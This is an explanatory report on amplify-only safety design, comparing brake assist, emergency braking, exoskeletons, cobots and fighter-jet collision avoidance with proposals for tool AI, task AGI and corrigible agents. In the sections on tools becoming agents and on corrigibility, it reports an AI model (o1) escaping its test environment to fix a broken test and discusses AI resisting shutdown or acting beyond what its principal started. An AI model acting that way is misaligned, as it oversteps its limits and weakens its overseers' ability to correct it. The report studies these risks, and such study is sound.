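# AI that amplifies but never initiates human actions, as a safety design

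## What it means for a person or a machine to start an action

In an amplify-only design, a machine may strengthen or complete an action only after a human has started it. Power steering works this way, since the motor adds force to a turn that the driver is already making. Similarly, an AI agent may book a flight or move files only once its user has told it to. One alternative design lets a machine act when no human does. Another, a form of mixed initiative, lets either the human or the machine start, depending on an estimate of which would do more good. Two braking systems in ordinary cars make it fairly easy to see what starting an action involves.

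### Two ways for a car to brake

Brake assist is for drivers who brake too weakly in an emergency. People who meet a sudden obstacle often press the pedal with only moderate force while they judge the danger, which uses up stopping distance. *Brake Assist*, a guide from the Canadian driver-education programme Brain on Board, explains that the system measures how fast and how far the pedal moves. If the press passes a threshold typical of panic braking, the system adds force beyond what the driver's foot supplies. In the mechanical version, the threshold is fixed. When a valve linked to the pedal passes a critical point, a lock engages and atmospheric pressure enters a vacuum booster, which applies the brakes harder. In the electronic version, a control unit compares the press with a stored pattern, which many units adjust to the driver's habits. Both versions set the threshold high so that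 ordinary stops do not trigger the system. When the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) tested five popular models, the pedal had to travel 5.7 centimetres on average, at about 57 centimetres per second, to trigger brake assist.

UN Regulation No. 139 is the international rule for brake assist systems, and its text appears in the Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 89/00* (2017). The regulation defines brake assist as a system that "deduces an emergency braking event from a characteristic of the driver's brake ...". Category A systems detect the emergency mainly from how hard the driver presses the pedal, and category B systems mainly from how fast.

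For category A, the regulation sets how much brake assist must reduce the pedal force needed for full braking. Let F_T be the pedal force at which assistance begins, and a_T the car's deceleration at that point, which must be between 3.5 and 5.0 m/s². Let a_ABS be the deceleration under full braking, when the anti-lock system is releasing and reapplying the brakes to keep the wheels from locking. If deceleration kept rising in proportion to force, full braking would take a force of F_T × a_ABS / a_T. The assistance must cut the part of that force above F_T by 40 to 80 per cent. For example, suppose assistance begins at 100 newtons and 4 m/s², and full braking is 9 m/s². Without assistance, the driver would need 225 newtons, which is 125 above the threshold. With assistance, the driver must need only 25 to 75 newtons above the threshold, or 125 to 175 in total.

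A Category B system instead responds to a very fast press of the brake pedal by raising the brake pressure to the most the car can use. In the test, the driver stamps on the pedal while the car is travelling at 100 km/h. From 0.8 seconds after the press begins, the driver holds the pedal with only 50 to 70 per cent of the force normally needed to set the anti-lock brakes cycling.

Neither mechanism monitors the road, so brake assist cannot detect a cyclist or warn the driver of one. If the driver presses the pedal gently, or squeezes it gradually while deciding what to do, the system detects no signs of panic and stays off.

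Automatic emergency braking is for drivers who do not brake at all. Radar, cameras or lidar (laser ranging) scan the path ahead for obstacles on a collision course. According to Transport Canada, the car usually warns the driver first, then brakes by itself if the driver does not react in time. The US rule, *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, in the electronic Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR), will apply to most makers of light vehicles from September 2029. It requires the system to work at speeds between 10 and 145 km/h when there is a vehicle ahead, and between 10 and 73 km/h when there is a pedestrian. In one of its tests, a car approaches a stationary vehicle at a steady speed between 10 and 80 km/h. The driver lifts off the accelerator within half a second of the warning and does nothing else, and the car must stop without touching the vehicle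 ahead.

The driver can override the automatic braking by turning the steering wheel, according to Transport Canada. However, Standard No. 127 bars manufacturers from fitting an off switch, with a few exceptions such as for police vehicles and towing.

A third system, dynamic brake support, falls between these two. NHTSA's *New Car Assessment Program (NCAP)* (2015) classes it as automatic emergency braking, along with crash imminent braking. Crash imminent braking is for when the driver is not braking, and dynamic brake support is for when the driver is braking too little. Dynamic brake support uses the forward sensors, so it detects the cyclist, but it adds force only if the driver's foot is already on the brake. NHTSA has described its purpose as increasing "braking effort initiated by the driver". How much a machine perceives therefore doesn't determine whether it may start an action.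 Product names don't reliably distinguish these systems. Transport Canada lists "intelligent brake assist" as another name for automatic emergency braking and "Dynamic Brake Support" as another name for brake assist. Toyota's manual for the Prius lists "pre-crash brake assist", which multiplies the driver's press, directly above "pre-crash braking", which needs no press.

### Starting, strengthening, finishing, agreeing

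Initiation is the event that starts an action where there was none. Its source can be a person, a machine or an outside event, as when heat bursts the glass bulb in a sprinkler head and the water comes on without anyone deciding to release it. In a car, the initiator can be identified by checking what happens when the driver doesn't press the brake pedal. Brake assist does nothing without that press, so the driver is the initiator. The machine is the initiator in crash imminent braking, which still brakes. An action that a machine starts without human approval is an autonomous intervention.

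Amplification makes a human's action stronger, faster or more precise without changing what the action is. When a driver presses the brake and the car adds braking force, the action is still slowing the car. If a hard press also made the car swerve into the next lane, the swerve would be a separate action that the driver had not started, even if it was welcome.

In completion, a machine carries out the remaining steps of an action that a human has begun. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a laboratory task in which students had to clear coloured boxes from a screen before the boxes reached its centre. In the "action support" mode, which is close to amplification, the student planned, picked a box and shared the work of clearing it with the computer. In the "batch processing" mode, which is completion,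 the student still planned and picked, but the computer did all the clearing. Completion requires more trust than amplification because a person who has handed over the remaining steps may be looking at something else when the machine takes them, whereas a driver whose braking is amplified keeps a foot on the pedal throughout.

Approving an action that a machine proposes is different from initiating it. Imagine a car that displays "Brake now?" and brakes only if the driver presses a button. Like brake assist, it never brakes without a human act. But a driver who presses the pedal to avoid a cyclist has noticed the cyclist and decided to stop, while a driver who presses the button may have noticed only the prompt. The machine selects the moment and the action, leaving out alternatives such as steering around the cyclist. People who initiate actions also control how many there are, but they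 lose that control when a machine makes the proposals, which could number two hundred a day.

When a machine proposes an action and a human approves it by pressing a button, the human literally starts the action. The word "initiation" is better kept for something narrower, because the literal sense covers both a person who saw a need and acted on it and a person who agreed that a machine had detected one. These two people may differ in whether they were paying attention and in how far they are responsible for the result. In the second case, the machine raised the matter and the human released the action, so the system is not amplify-only, but it does not intervene autonomously either.

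The fourth possibility is a machine that goes ahead unless the human objects. Unlike a machine that needs approval, it still acts when the person is asleep, distracted or out of the room, as the last column of the table shows.

| Arrangement | Who starts | Who finishes | Who can stop it | If the person does nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human starts, machine strengthens | Human | Human and machine together | Human, by letting go | No action |
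| Human starts, machine completes | Human | Machine | Human, if the design allows cancelling | No action |
| Machine proposes, human approves | Machine opens, human releases | Usually the machine | Human, by withholding the yes | No action |
| Machine acts, human may veto | Machine | Machine | Human, if quick enough | The action goes ahead |

Only the top two rows are amplify-only designs. Automatic emergency braking that engages without a pedal press belongs in the bottom row, though the driver has very little time to veto it. Designs in that row count as autonomous intervention even when the human had ample opportunity to object, because not objecting is different from approving.

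### The 1978 levels of automation

Engineers usually sort such arrangements on the ten-level scale from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978). In the wording most later authors use, reprinted in *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* (2019), the computer offers no help at level 1. At levels 2 to 4 it offers a full set of alternatives, then a few, then one. At level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it gives the human a limited time to veto the suggestion before acting. From level 7 up it acts on its own. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in what it tells the human, and at level 10 it ignores the human.

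Two of the four arrangements fit the scale clearly. Approval is level 5 and the veto is level 6, with emergency braking at about level 6 or 7. Completion and brake assist fit badly. *Discovering the Sweet Spot of Human-Computer Configurations* describes completion at the lowest levels of the original scale, where the human does everything until the computer takes over to carry out the decision. The later wording of level 1 leaves out completion because the human takes all decisions and actions. Brake assist has no level in either version because it doesn't suggest or select an action, but helps carry one out while the human is also carrying it out.

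The deeper problem is that the scale has only one dimension, but several things vary along it besides who starts the action. Kaber and Endsley report that Sheridan and Verplank built the levels by assigning five functions, "gets", "selects", "starts", "approves" and "tells", to the human or the computer. Moving up a level can therefore change who picks the option, or who informs whom, without changing who started the action. Level 7, where the computer acts and then reports, fits a program that launched itself as well as one that its user launched a minute ago. A revised eight-step version on PetroWiki's *Levels of automation*, a page for petroleum engineers, comes closer to the distinction because at one step the human asks for options and at the next the computer offers them, but the steps above that don't distinguish who asked.

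Others have tried to repair the 1978 scale. Kaber and Endsley's ten levels divide the work into monitoring, generating options, selecting one and implementing it, which lets them include action support and batch processing. They still have no category for starting an action, and the human and the machine share monitoring at every level from 2 to 9. Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, calls the 1978 scale "mind-limiting" because it treats automation and human control as a trade-off. He puts them on two separate axes so that a design can score high on both. This allows for a powerful machine under firm human control, but it does not specify which of them starts an action.

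Sheridan and Verplank also distinguished sharing control, where human and computer work on the same task at the same time, from trading it, where they take turns. Like their levels of automation, this distinction does not isolate who starts an action. De Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022), in *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, classify both a system that the driver switches on with a button and emergency braking, which switches itself on, as traded control.

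### Errors, attention and software

A miss is a needed action that nobody takes, or that comes too weakly or too late. A miss can happen because sensors fail to detect a pedestrian, or because the driver of a car that has only brake assist never presses the pedal. A false action is one taken when none was needed or wanted. In the Standard No. 127 test for false actions, the car drives toward a steel plate of the kind that road crews lay over trenches, which is harmless to cross. The system must not add 0.25 g or more to the deceleration that manual braking would produce. Both kinds of braking system make both kinds of error, and researchers have measured the rates.

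Automation complacency is the decline in a person's checking and attention when a machine usually gets things right. Kaber and Endsley associate it with highly reliable automation, which operators easily come to trust heavily. They report that complacent operators control the system less accurately and detect failures more slowly.

A language-model agent is a language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, that pursues a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, files or a command line. Its user types a sentence, and the agent may take hundreds of steps in response. It is much harder to say which of those steps the human started than it is in a car, where the driver presses a pedal.

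## The case for requiring a human to start every action

The case for requiring a human to start every action is older than language models. In the 1990s, interface designers argued over whether software should take the initiative, while engineers built machines that could not move until someone pushed them. Current proposals for AI draw on both that debate and those machines.

### The debate between Shneiderman and Maes

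Ben Shneiderman, who headed a human-computer interaction laboratory at the University of Maryland, debated Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory at two conferences in early 1997. *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents* (Shneiderman and Maes, 1997) contains excerpts. Shneiderman defended direct manipulation, his name for interfaces in which people point at visible objects, make small reversible changes and see each result at once. His FilmFinder program showed 1,500 films as coloured dots on a chart. The display changed only when users moved a control, such as a slider that narrowed the set by length or year, and it responded within a tenth of a second. Shneiderman wrote in *Direct Manipulation for Comprehensible, Predictable and Controllable User Interfaces* that people gain confidence from such systems because they are "the initiators of action".

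Maes wanted software that learns a person's habits and acts on them without being asked. One of her group's programs, Letizia, watched its user browse the web and looked ahead for pages that matched their interests. Another, the Remembrance Agent, brought up earlier emails from the sender of the message on the screen. Maes argued that the web was too large and changeable to lay out on a chart, that most new users had no training, and that the number of tasks kept growing. She said that people with too many tasks have to delegate some of them, and that even a perfect interface for repairing her car would not make her want to repair it.

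Only some of Maes's examples conflict with requiring a human to start every action. In Kasbah, an online marketplace, a user could tell an agent to sell a CD for $12, go no lower than $9 and take up to two months. The agent then haggled with buyers to complete the sale the user had started. Firefly, by contrast, recommended films that people had never asked about. Both systems were called agents in the debate, so a good part of what Maes defended is compatible with an amplify-only design.

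The stakes were also low. Maes said she chose problems where mistakes would do little harm, since it would be very hard to build agents that always do the right thing. When someone in the audience asked about cockpits and medical systems, Shneiderman replied that operators who cannot predict an automatic system tend to switch it off, even when it could help them. His answer supports making machines predictable, but it doesn't address what happens when an operator fails to act at all.

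Maes conceded that users must be able to understand an agent and bypass it. Shneiderman in turn accepted adaptive algorithms "below the table", as in a car engine that adjusts its fuel mixture while the driver turns the key. He favoured automation that amplifies what users can do, provided they keep control and responsibility.

Shneiderman returned to the debates more than twenty years later in *Human-Centered AI*, published in Issues in Science and Technology. He blames designs that put autonomy first for stock market flash crashes, failures of missile systems in the second Iraq War and the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. These cases show that such harms happen, but he doesn't weigh them against the harms that autonomous systems prevent. He also doesn't apply the principle everywhere. He wants carmakers to improve collision avoidance, which he calls a proven method, though some of these systems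 brake without the driver. His objection is strongest where a machine would replace something people can do for themselves. Instead of a home robot that clears the table for an older person, for example, he suggests a small dishwasher built into the table so the person can slide the plates in.

### Machines that need a push

Engineers were meanwhile building human initiation into hardware. *Human-robot interaction via the transfer of power and information signals* (Kazerooni, 1990) describes "extenders", robot arms that a person wears to gain strength. When the wearer pushes, the machine pushes the same way with more force. Kazerooni's *On the Role of Exchange of Power and Information Signals* contrasts this with an electric mixer. A person starts the mixer by pressing a button, but puts no effort into the mixing and feels none of the load on the blades. The wearer of an extender supplies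 part of the force throughout and feels a scaled-down version of the load. The work therefore stops when the wearer lets go, whereas a mixer keeps running after the person releases the button.

The first cobots, or collaborative robots, added no force of their own. Peshkin and Colgate (1996), in *"Cobots" work with people*, describe the simplest one, a single wheel under a handle. A motor steers the wheel but does not drive it, and a sensor measures how the person pushes. In open space, the computer turns the wheel to follow the push, so the handle seems to move freely. At a boundary set in software, the computer turns the wheel parallel to the boundary, and the person feels a hard, smooth wall. Car workers could use such walls to guide a heavy dashboard through a door frame.

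*Nonholonomic Haptic Display* (Colgate, Peshkin and Wannasuphoprasit, 1996) gives the steering rule for open space. A wheel rolling at speed u and turning at rate ω accelerates sideways at uω. To feel like an ordinary object of mass M, the cobot must accelerate at F/M when pushed sideways with force F, so the computer sets ω = F/(uM). The steering axis passes through the point where the wheel touches the floor, so turning the wheel doesn't push the handle.

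The safety property here is passivity: a passive device cannot give out more energy than it has stored or received. If f is the force the device exerts on a person's hand, v is the hand's velocity and E₀ is the energy stored at the start, then at every later time t

∫₀ᵗ f · v dt ≤ E₀.

A cobot at rest on a level floor has no stored energy to release through the handle, so E₀ is zero and it cannot set the hand moving, whatever the software does. Peshkin and Colgate wrote that "no amount of malevolent steering" by the computer could make the cobot move on its own. In *Cobot Architecture* (2001), Peshkin, Colgate and colleagues make the same point about robots with only brakes at their joints, which cannot generate movement even when hardware or software fails.

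A passive device can still move in a direction the person doesn't want, because the person supplies the energy but the computer controls the direction. Colgate and colleagues note that when someone runs the cobot straight into a virtual wall at speed, the wheel has to turn 90 degrees and will throw the person's hand sideways. Similarly, a faulty program could steer a moving dashboard into a bystander. Such accidents require a human push, but the person pushing may not have intended the result.

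A passive machine also can't make anyone stronger. An amplifier needs its own power supply, and then only its controller keeps it still when nobody is pushing. Kazerooni, Racine and colleagues (2005), in *On the Control of the Berkeley Lower Extremity Exoskeleton (BLEEX)*, show how this can fail. BLEEX is a pair of powered legs that carried a 34 kg load at 1.3 metres per second. Its controller doesn't measure the wearer's push. It measures how the legs are moving and drives the motors to add to that movement, which is positive feedback. For a single joint, let d be the torque from the wearer, S the joint's response to that torque, G its response to a motor command, and C the controller's setting. The joint's velocity v is then

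v = S·d + G·C·v, which gives v = S·d / (1 − GC).

If the designers set GC to 0.9, the wearer's push has ten times its unaided effect. The push produces some movement, the motors add 0.9 of that, then 0.9 of the addition, and so on, until the total approaches ten. If GC reaches 1, the additions no longer shrink, and any slight disturbance keeps growing after the push has ended, much as a microphone howls when it picks up its own loudspeaker.

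To set GC, the designers need a model of how the joint responds to its motors. In this simple case, GC rises from 0.9 to 1 if the joint responds about 11 per cent more strongly than the model predicts. For an amplification of α, the margin of error is 1/(α − 1), so a machine that doubles the wearer's push could tolerate an error of up to 100 per cent. More amplification leaves less room for error before the machine starts to move by itself. Kazerooni and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs an accurate model and becomes unstable in some cases without one.

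The BLEEX team also acknowledges that the exoskeleton can't tell whose push it is amplifying. If a passer-by shoves its legs, they move as if the wearer had pushed them, and the wearer has to step quickly to stay upright. The team accepted this because a machine that balanced itself would move in ways the wearer didn't expect. According to *Positive feedback in powered exoskeletons* (Norris, Marsh and colleagues, 2007), such machines rely on the wearer's nerves and muscles for stability.

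Better sensors help with only part of this. Thomas, Campbell and colleagues, in *Formulating and Deploying Strength Amplification Controllers for Lower-Body Walking Exoskeletons*, measured the wearer's force directly, but they write that feedback hiding a machine's inertia from its wearer cannot be passive. They tune their exoskeleton by widening the range of frequencies it amplifies until it begins to vibrate, which marks the limit.

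### Four arguments for a human start

One argument is that the rule prevents harm from actions that no human started. If a machine cannot start an action, its designers don't need to foresee everything that might wrongly trigger it. A car with only brake assist, for example, will never brake by itself for a harmless steel plate. Under the same rule, an AI agent could not email every customer unprompted. This guarantee doesn't depend on the machine's judgement being good, so it is most valuable when people understand the machine least. However, it covers only how an action starts, and something has to enforce it. A cobot has no motor to start a movement, which is a much stronger assurance than the well-tuned controller in the BLEEX exoskeleton.

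Another argument is that a human start is evidence that someone wants the action. A person often knows things that a machine's sensors don't pick up, such as why the fridge door is open. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an action is right at one moment in 10,000. A detector catches 99 per cent of those moments and gives a false alarm at 0.1 per cent of the others. When it fires, the action is right only about 9 per cent of the time, because wrong moments are far more common. Suppose also that a person starts the action at 90 per cent of the right moments and 0.1 per cent of the wrong ones. If the person and the detector err independently, the action is right about 99 per cent of the time when the detector fires and the person starts the action.

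Requiring a human to start every action means that nothing happens in the tenth of cases where action is right but the person does not act. The benefit also depends on the person judging independently of the machine's detector, and someone who agrees to a machine's prompt may only be deferring to the detector. Supporters of this requirement should therefore prefer that a person start each action rather than approve it when prompted, though many of them accept either.

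Shneiderman had a related reason to distrust software that guesses what people want. He thought even an occasional wrong guess makes people stop to check what happened and worry about what will happen next. He describes EAGER, a program by Allen Cypher that watched people work and, when it noticed two similar sequences of steps, showed a small smiling cat and offered to continue the repetition. Cypher tested it with seven people and had some success on two tasks, but generalising the approach proved difficult. Shneiderman thought it better to give people visual tools for stating their intentions.

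Shneiderman considered responsibility the central issue of the 1997 debates. He complained that press reports held computers responsible, when the cause was always a programmer or an operator. When a person starts each action, investigators can begin with who started it and when. Shneiderman later proposed logs for AI systems, modelled on aircraft flight recorders, so that investigators could trace failures and near misses.

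Maes replied that people should answer for the agents they delegate to, and that the problem is no different for agents than for other software. This is partly right, since whoever installs a proactive agent has also started something. But months later that person may have no idea what the agent is about to do, whereas someone who starts a particular action at least knows of it. This advantage shrinks as the machine does more on its own after the start. Even when a person starts a simple action, several people can share the blame. At the second debate, a colleague took pictures with Shneiderman's autofocus camera, and most were blurred because the camera had focused on a poster behind the speakers. Although the colleague had pressed the shutter every time, Shneiderman blamed himself for not explaining the camera, as well as the colleague for using it wrongly and perhaps the manufacturer for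 giving no warning, but everyone could still work out what had gone wrong.

Requiring a human to start every action also limits how much machines can do, because human attention is limited. If N people each start s actions a day, and each start leads to k machine steps, the machines take N × s × k steps a day. In pure amplification k is 1, so a faulty machine can do damage no faster than people can act. In completion k may be large, so the requirement is an effective limit only if k is also limited. For example, a user who sets an agent twenty tasks of 300 steps each sets off 6,000 steps in a day, too many for them to read.

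Maes drew the opposite conclusion from the scarcity of human attention, arguing that people need machines that act without waiting for it. In a discussion attached to Arbital's *Task-directed AGI*, one participant goes further, arguing that the human effort required could grow exponentially if people need AI advice for every medium-term decision they must make, and the systems giving that advice need human decisions too. Supporters of the rule have to accept that limiting machine action also limits its usefulness.

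### AI that waits for instructions

The purest AI version of the rule is tool AI, a system that only computes and reports. It might classify a scan or predict a price, while people take all the actions. This is stricter than an amplify-only design because a tool AI is not allowed even to finish a task its user began. It is looser in another respect, because it can recommend an action nobody had thought of, and the person who carries it out is then closer to approving the action than to initiating it.

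Arbital, an online reference on AI alignment, describes something closer to the amplify-only idea. A "task AGI" is a highly capable general system that follows a series of limited orders from humans, unlike a "sovereign", which pursues long-term goals on its own. Limited orders cap k, the number of steps per start, because the task ends and the system has no reason to keep putting more effort into it. The system can also ask its user questions before and during the work, and explaining one task may be easier than explaining everything people value. Arbital suggests that this might only reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult". It calls moral hazard the obvious drawback, because the system is a constant temptation to its users.

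Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, then at the AI company Hugging Face, argued in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people rise as users hand over more control. They rank systems on a scale from a model whose output has no influence on what the program does next to an agent that writes and runs new code. The scale measures control over the steps, not who started them. A user could launch an agent at the top of the scale with one sentence, so a rule about starting would not by itself meet their concern.

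A design for CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, shows the difference between starting an action and approving it. *Proposal of an AI-Based Support Assistant for the ALICE-FIT Detector Setup* (Mermer, Muszyński and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for the operators of a detector that triggers data-taking in one of CERN's large experiments. At first the assistant would only read alarms, measurements and manuals. Later it could help to change the equipment's state, for instance by resetting a group of circuit boards, but it "never initiates write actions autonomously". Instead it proposes a command, explains why and previews the low-level operations. An operator with the right permissions must confirm the command, and separate software then blocks it if the detector is in an unsafe state.

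Despite that wording, the operator approves actions rather than starting them. The assistant monitors the data, notices the anomaly and picks the remedy, and it would also send texts, emails and repair tickets to experts unasked. The designers plan to count manual interventions per shift and hope the number falls. The operator can veto each write action, which secures the first of the benefits above, but the assistant decides how many proposals there are and when they appear. The design may well be sensible for a control room, where operators have to combine information from several screens under time pressure. Its safety would depend on the operator's scrutiny and the automatic checks, not on anyone having thought of the action beforehand.

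### Predicting what the user would do

*LLMs as amplifiers, not assistants* proposes training language models as amplifiers, which predict what their users would have produced with more time, energy or resources. Companies now train models as assistants with a character and goals of their own, and hope that the goals are good. The proposal describes an amplifier as a function from the current state and the user's volition to a new state, where the state could be a document, an inbox or a codebase. If a user asked for an essay on the American Civil War, the model would predict the essay that user would write after several hours of research.

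The safety argument is that a prediction of what the user will do next has a right answer. Even a perfect autocomplete, for example, would never suggest text that works against its user unless the user was about to type it. An assistant's character cannot be checked this way, because no real person exists whose behaviour would settle what the assistant should do in a new situation.

The author concedes that this guarantee weakens as the imagined user gains resources, and uses writing a story as an example. A model that predicts the story its user would write alone in an afternoon is predicting something that could easily happen, but it will never write better than the user. A year of work is harder to predict. One technique for doing so is iterated distillation and amplification, which trains a model to imitate a person who may consult the model, then repeats the process with the improved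 model. For some tasks the imagined situation also stops making sense, as when a user spends a year on one email to a manager. With a million dollars the user would hire a film crew, and the model would have to simulate those people too, including any who deceive their employer. In the extreme case, the user's only resource is a helpful assistant who does everything, which is the arrangement the proposal was meant to replace.

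Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward, weakens the guarantee further. As the author admits, a model trained this way is hardly predicting anything. The author falls back on the idea that training might take longer to go wrong if it starts from a model of the user rather than an assistant, but calls this a wild guess. The guarantee is therefore strongest where the model adds least, and the proposal has no equivalent of BLEEX's equation for determining how much amplification is too much. In the post's only trial, which concerned style, the author used Claude Opus 4 to draft the post from an outline and past writing, and still had to edit it heavily.

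A more basic difficulty is that the proposal doesn't require a human to start each action. It lets the model infer the user's volition from past behaviour or from clues in the state itself, so an amplifier attached to an inbox could answer a message the user hadn't seen because it inferred that the user would have answered it. The Arbital discussion describes a similar system that asks its human for instructions only occasionally and otherwise follows the instructions it predicts. Its defender argues that this adds no catastrophic risk unless the predictions are wrong, and that a system would hardly fail to predict that people don't want to die. The other side answers that predicting human wishes in full is much harder than carrying out one cautious order. Whichever side is right, a predicted instruction can't replace a real one in the four arguments, because it gives the machine no new evidence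 and takes up no human attention.

### Corrigibility as the only goal

Max Harms of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute would build deference into the system's motives. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct it, change it and shut it down. In *Corrigibility as a Singular Target*, Potham and Harms (2025) propose making corrigibility a model's sole overriding aim, so that it seeks to empower a designated person, the principal, to guide and control it. They worry that almost any other goal gives a capable system reasons to resist shutdown and gather resources, since both help it achieve the goal. A purely corrigible system would stop when told and would preserve itself only so that its principal still had a working tool. They link this to tool AI and want laws that make principals accountable for what their systems do.

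Potham and Harms give training examples that come close to the definition of amplification. In one, a principal tells the agent to throw away all the food in the pantry, and the agent gives the unexpired cans to a food bank. They mark this as a failure because the agent was pursuing something other than the principal's control. Even if the donation was welcome, it was a different action from the one the principal had started.

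In another example, an agent notices an open fridge door, closes it without being told to, and reports having done so. An amplify-only robot would leave the door alone, but Potham and Harms mark the agent's action as correct because the principal can reopen a wrongly closed door and let the food warm up later, but can't recover food that spoils because the door stayed open. Corrigibility therefore protects a person's power to correct the machine, which sometimes favours acting first. Potham and Harms offer a research plan and have yet to test models of different sizes, so it is unknown how reliably training could produce such judgement.

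### Whether tools turn into agents

The best-known objection to tool AI is that it will lose out to AI agents. Gwern argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems confined to computation will be less valuable than systems that act, because a human who approves and executes everything slows the work down. Gwern argues that they will also be less intelligent. Choosing which data to collect, which experiment to run or which calculation to try next is itself a kind of action, and a system that can learn to choose well will improve faster than one that only receives what people give it.

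*Tools want to become agents* adds that a tool may itself recommend being turned into an agent. If its owner asks for the best plan to reach some goal, that plan will make good use of every available resource. The AI may be the most capable of these, so the plan would be to let it act. Requiring a human to start every action wouldn't prevent this, because the owner would start the agent by following the plan.

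One reply to Gwern is that tools and agents will specialise. On this view, agents will be useful, but most of the intelligence will come from very large models trained to predict fixed data, since few methods turn computing power into ability so efficiently. An agent would then be a thin layer on top of a tool. This may reasonably explain where the ability comes from, but it offers little reassurance about safety, because a thin layer is easy to add. Within weeks of OpenAI opening its language model to outside programmers in June 2020, someone had connected it to a command line and tried to make it run autonomously.

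*Aren't AIs just tools?*, from If Anyone Builds It, argues that developers can't get docile tools merely by wanting them, because training a model to be more effective also tends to make it more driven. One of its examples is OpenAI's o1, which got out of its test environment to fix a broken test. This example is particularly awkward for an amplify-only design because people had started the action by giving o1 the task, and o1 then took a step that none of them had in mind.

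Gwern's objection is stronger against tool AI than against the amplify-only rule. A user who starts a task and leaves an agent to finish it gets most of the speed that Gwern describes, and the agent can choose its own experiments along the way. Companies already sell such agents. There is still commercial pressure against the rule, because a firm whose agents wait for instructions each morning misses out on the work that a rival's agents find for themselves overnight.

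## The case for machines that act when no human does

An amplify-only machine does nothing when the human is absent, unconscious, too slow or unaware of the danger. Failing to act can kill people, as acting wrongly can, so the rule fails in some of the emergencies where people most need help. Automatic emergency braking exists for this reason, and some people would extend the argument to AI that acts against its own user's wrongdoing. Some of the best evidence comes from fighter aircraft, because the US Air Force left the last action to the pilot for years before giving it to a machine.

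### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots sometimes fly a working aircraft into the ground. A hard turn can drain blood from the brain until the pilot passes out. In cloud, a pilot may feel level when the aircraft is upside down and diving. Blackouts last 12 seconds on average, and pilots need another 15 seconds to recover, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025). A jet descending at 125 metres per second loses nearly 3.4 kilometres in those 27 seconds. Flying a working aircraft into the ground accounts for 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics cited in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

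The Air Force first tried six different warning systems on the F-16, but programme manager Amy Burns told Air Force Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour hadn't changed. Unconscious pilots couldn't respond, and conscious ones often ignored the warnings or switched them off because they came too early. Aircraft and missions also changed over those years, so this was not a controlled comparison, but six attempts with no visible effect are fairly strong evidence against relying on the pilot to respond.

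The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which entered service on F-16s in 2014, takes the controls itself. Before take-off, the pilot loads a digital map of terrain heights, and the navigation system locates the aircraft on it. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, a set of slides by Skoog, the project's manager at NASA, describes the later steps. The computer groups the terrain heights in an area ahead into distance bands and keeps the highest in each band to form a two-dimensional profile. It also predicts the path the aircraft would follow in a recovery: a short delay, a roll to wings level, a pull-up at 5 g (five times the force of gravity) and a climb. When the predicted path touches the profile, the autopilot carries out the recovery.

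A fixed height would be a poor trigger, as a simplified case shows. Suppose a jet is diving towards flat ground at speed v and angle γ, with its wings level. About 1 g of the 5 g pull-up only cancels gravity, so the jet's path bends into an arc of radius r ≈ v²/4g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. If the pull-up begins after τ seconds, the height the jet needs is

h = vτ sin γ + r(1 − cos γ).

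At 250 metres per second, with half a second to spare, the jet needs about 280 metres of altitude to recover from a 30-degree dive and about 910 metres to recover from a 60-degree dive. The engineers therefore measured danger by τ, the "available reaction time" before it is too late to recover.

Pilots flew towards terrain in different conditions and pulled up at their comfort limit, to find out how long the machine should wait. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, explain that the pilots then rated their anxiety to show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than intended. Burns said that pilots didn't want to get closer than about 1.5 seconds. Engineers call this interval the nuisance budget, because a machine can act within it without annoying the pilot. They set Auto GCAS to act with 0.25 to 0.8 seconds left, which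 is too late for a pilot to recover unaided.

Waiting also makes the pilot's inaction informative. Supporters of amplify-only designs argue that a human starting an action is evidence that someone wants it. Here, a pilot who knew the ground was close would already have pulled up, so not having done so with 0.8 seconds left is good evidence that the pilot is unconscious or mistaken. This inference holds only while pilots keep to their old safety margins. Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots who trust the system too much may fly more aggressively. They also warn that pilots could misuse the display's two arrows, which converge as an automatic recovery approaches, to judge how close to the ground they can go.

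The designers ranked three rules. The first is to do no harm, which in Skoog's wording means manoeuvring only with "reasonable certainty" of not making the situation worse. The second is not to impede the pilot's mission, and the third is to prevent collisions. Under this ranking, the system should not intervene when the navigation or map data fail an integrity check, because avoiding a mistaken manoeuvre takes priority over preventing a possible collision. This caution need not make the system much less effective, since the designers still aimed to prevent up to 98 per cent of the kinds of accident in the historical record.

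Pilots can end a recovery at any time, and they can also add to it. In the system's first save, the autopilot started the recovery from a steep strafing dive. The pilot amplified it by pulling 7 g and recovered about 400 metres higher than the autopilot would have managed alone.

The F-16 programme also built the Pilot Activated Recovery System, which lets a disoriented pilot start an automated recovery by hand (Fabara, 2012, *Keeping the warfighter safe*). In this report's terms, that is completion. It works for pilots who realise they have lost their bearings, but it can't help one who is unconscious or who wrongly feels level. This gap matters because the Air Force has named disorientation as the most common cause of the dangerous flight attitudes that trigger automatic recoveries.

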